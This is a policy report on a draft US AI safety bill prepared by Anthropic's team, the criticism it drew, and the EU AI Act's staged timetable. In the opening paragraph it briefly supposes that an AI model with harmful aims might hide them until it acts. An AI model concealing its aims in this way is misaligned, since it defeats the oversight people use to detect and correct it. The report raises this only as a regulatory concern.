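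The last objection is the most serious, given how fast Anthropic expects AI to improve. The imminence requirement also works poorly for loss of control. A department could show a court that a model gives out working instructions for a weapon, but a model with harmful aims might give no clear sign of them until it acts.

Hashim thinks the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Mowshowitz notes that the department could get a temporary court order in an emergency without first notifying the developer, but he thinks the government should be able to block a model first and argue afterwards.

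Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put some of the framework's ideas into legal language and left out others. He said the company would rewrite the section on state laws, which was "not precise enough". He defended the courts' role in guarding against abuse of a substantial power, but accepted that the bar can't be so high that nobody ever uses that power. He said the damage threshold came from California law and it was probably time to reconsider it.

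Some of this is fair. Anthropic's June framework had already listed court enforcement as one option, and the 50-person threshold caused much less anger when California adopted it. But the framework also suggested licensing evaluators and set a strict condition for overriding state law. On these points the draft was weaker than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

On 7 December, Amodei said that he had never read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He took responsibility and agreed that the section on state laws was too broad. 凤凰网 reports that he said he hadn't read it because it was not a serious attempt to pass a bill, and that he would have read every word twice if it had been. He also listed states where Anthropic had pushed for laws stronger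 than SB 53, including Florida, Utah and Massachusetts, and promised to lobby in person over the coming months.

His post drew new criticism, much of it from people who asked why the head of a private AI company should be designing the law. Congress is free to ignore him. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

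### Rules for present harms

Lawmakers elsewhere mostly deal with the short-term tier. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals in the United States concern bias, discrimination or deceiving consumers, and that New York's RAISE Act is unusual in aiming to prevent catastrophe.

The European Union's AI Act covers a wider range of risks in one law. It sorts AI systems by how dangerous their use is. It bans some uses outright, and among those it allows, the strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for hiring, education and access to essential services. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

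The Act came into force in August 2024, but the EU is applying it in stages and changed the timetable in July 2026. The main dates are now as follows:

| Requirement | Date |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems new to the market | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk systems in hiring, education and similar fields | 2 December 2027 |
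| Rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The marks must be machine-readable, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, so a social network could detect and label a deepfake automatically. This is a limited remedy for misinformation, because the marks identify AI-made content whether or not it is true, and lies that people write themselves will go unmarked.

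The change delays the rules for hiring tools by 16 months from their original date of 2 August 2026. The same reform gives companies more freedom to process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. That could help, since a company can't easily check whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without knowing which group each person belongs to.

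The history of the Act gives some support to Amodei's advice to legislate for future AI. The European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, more than six years before the hiring rules will apply, so a government that waits for a harm to become obvious may then wait as long for a remedy. But the proposal also shows how hard it is to legislate ahead. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that it had no chapter on general-purpose models until legislators added one during the negotiations.
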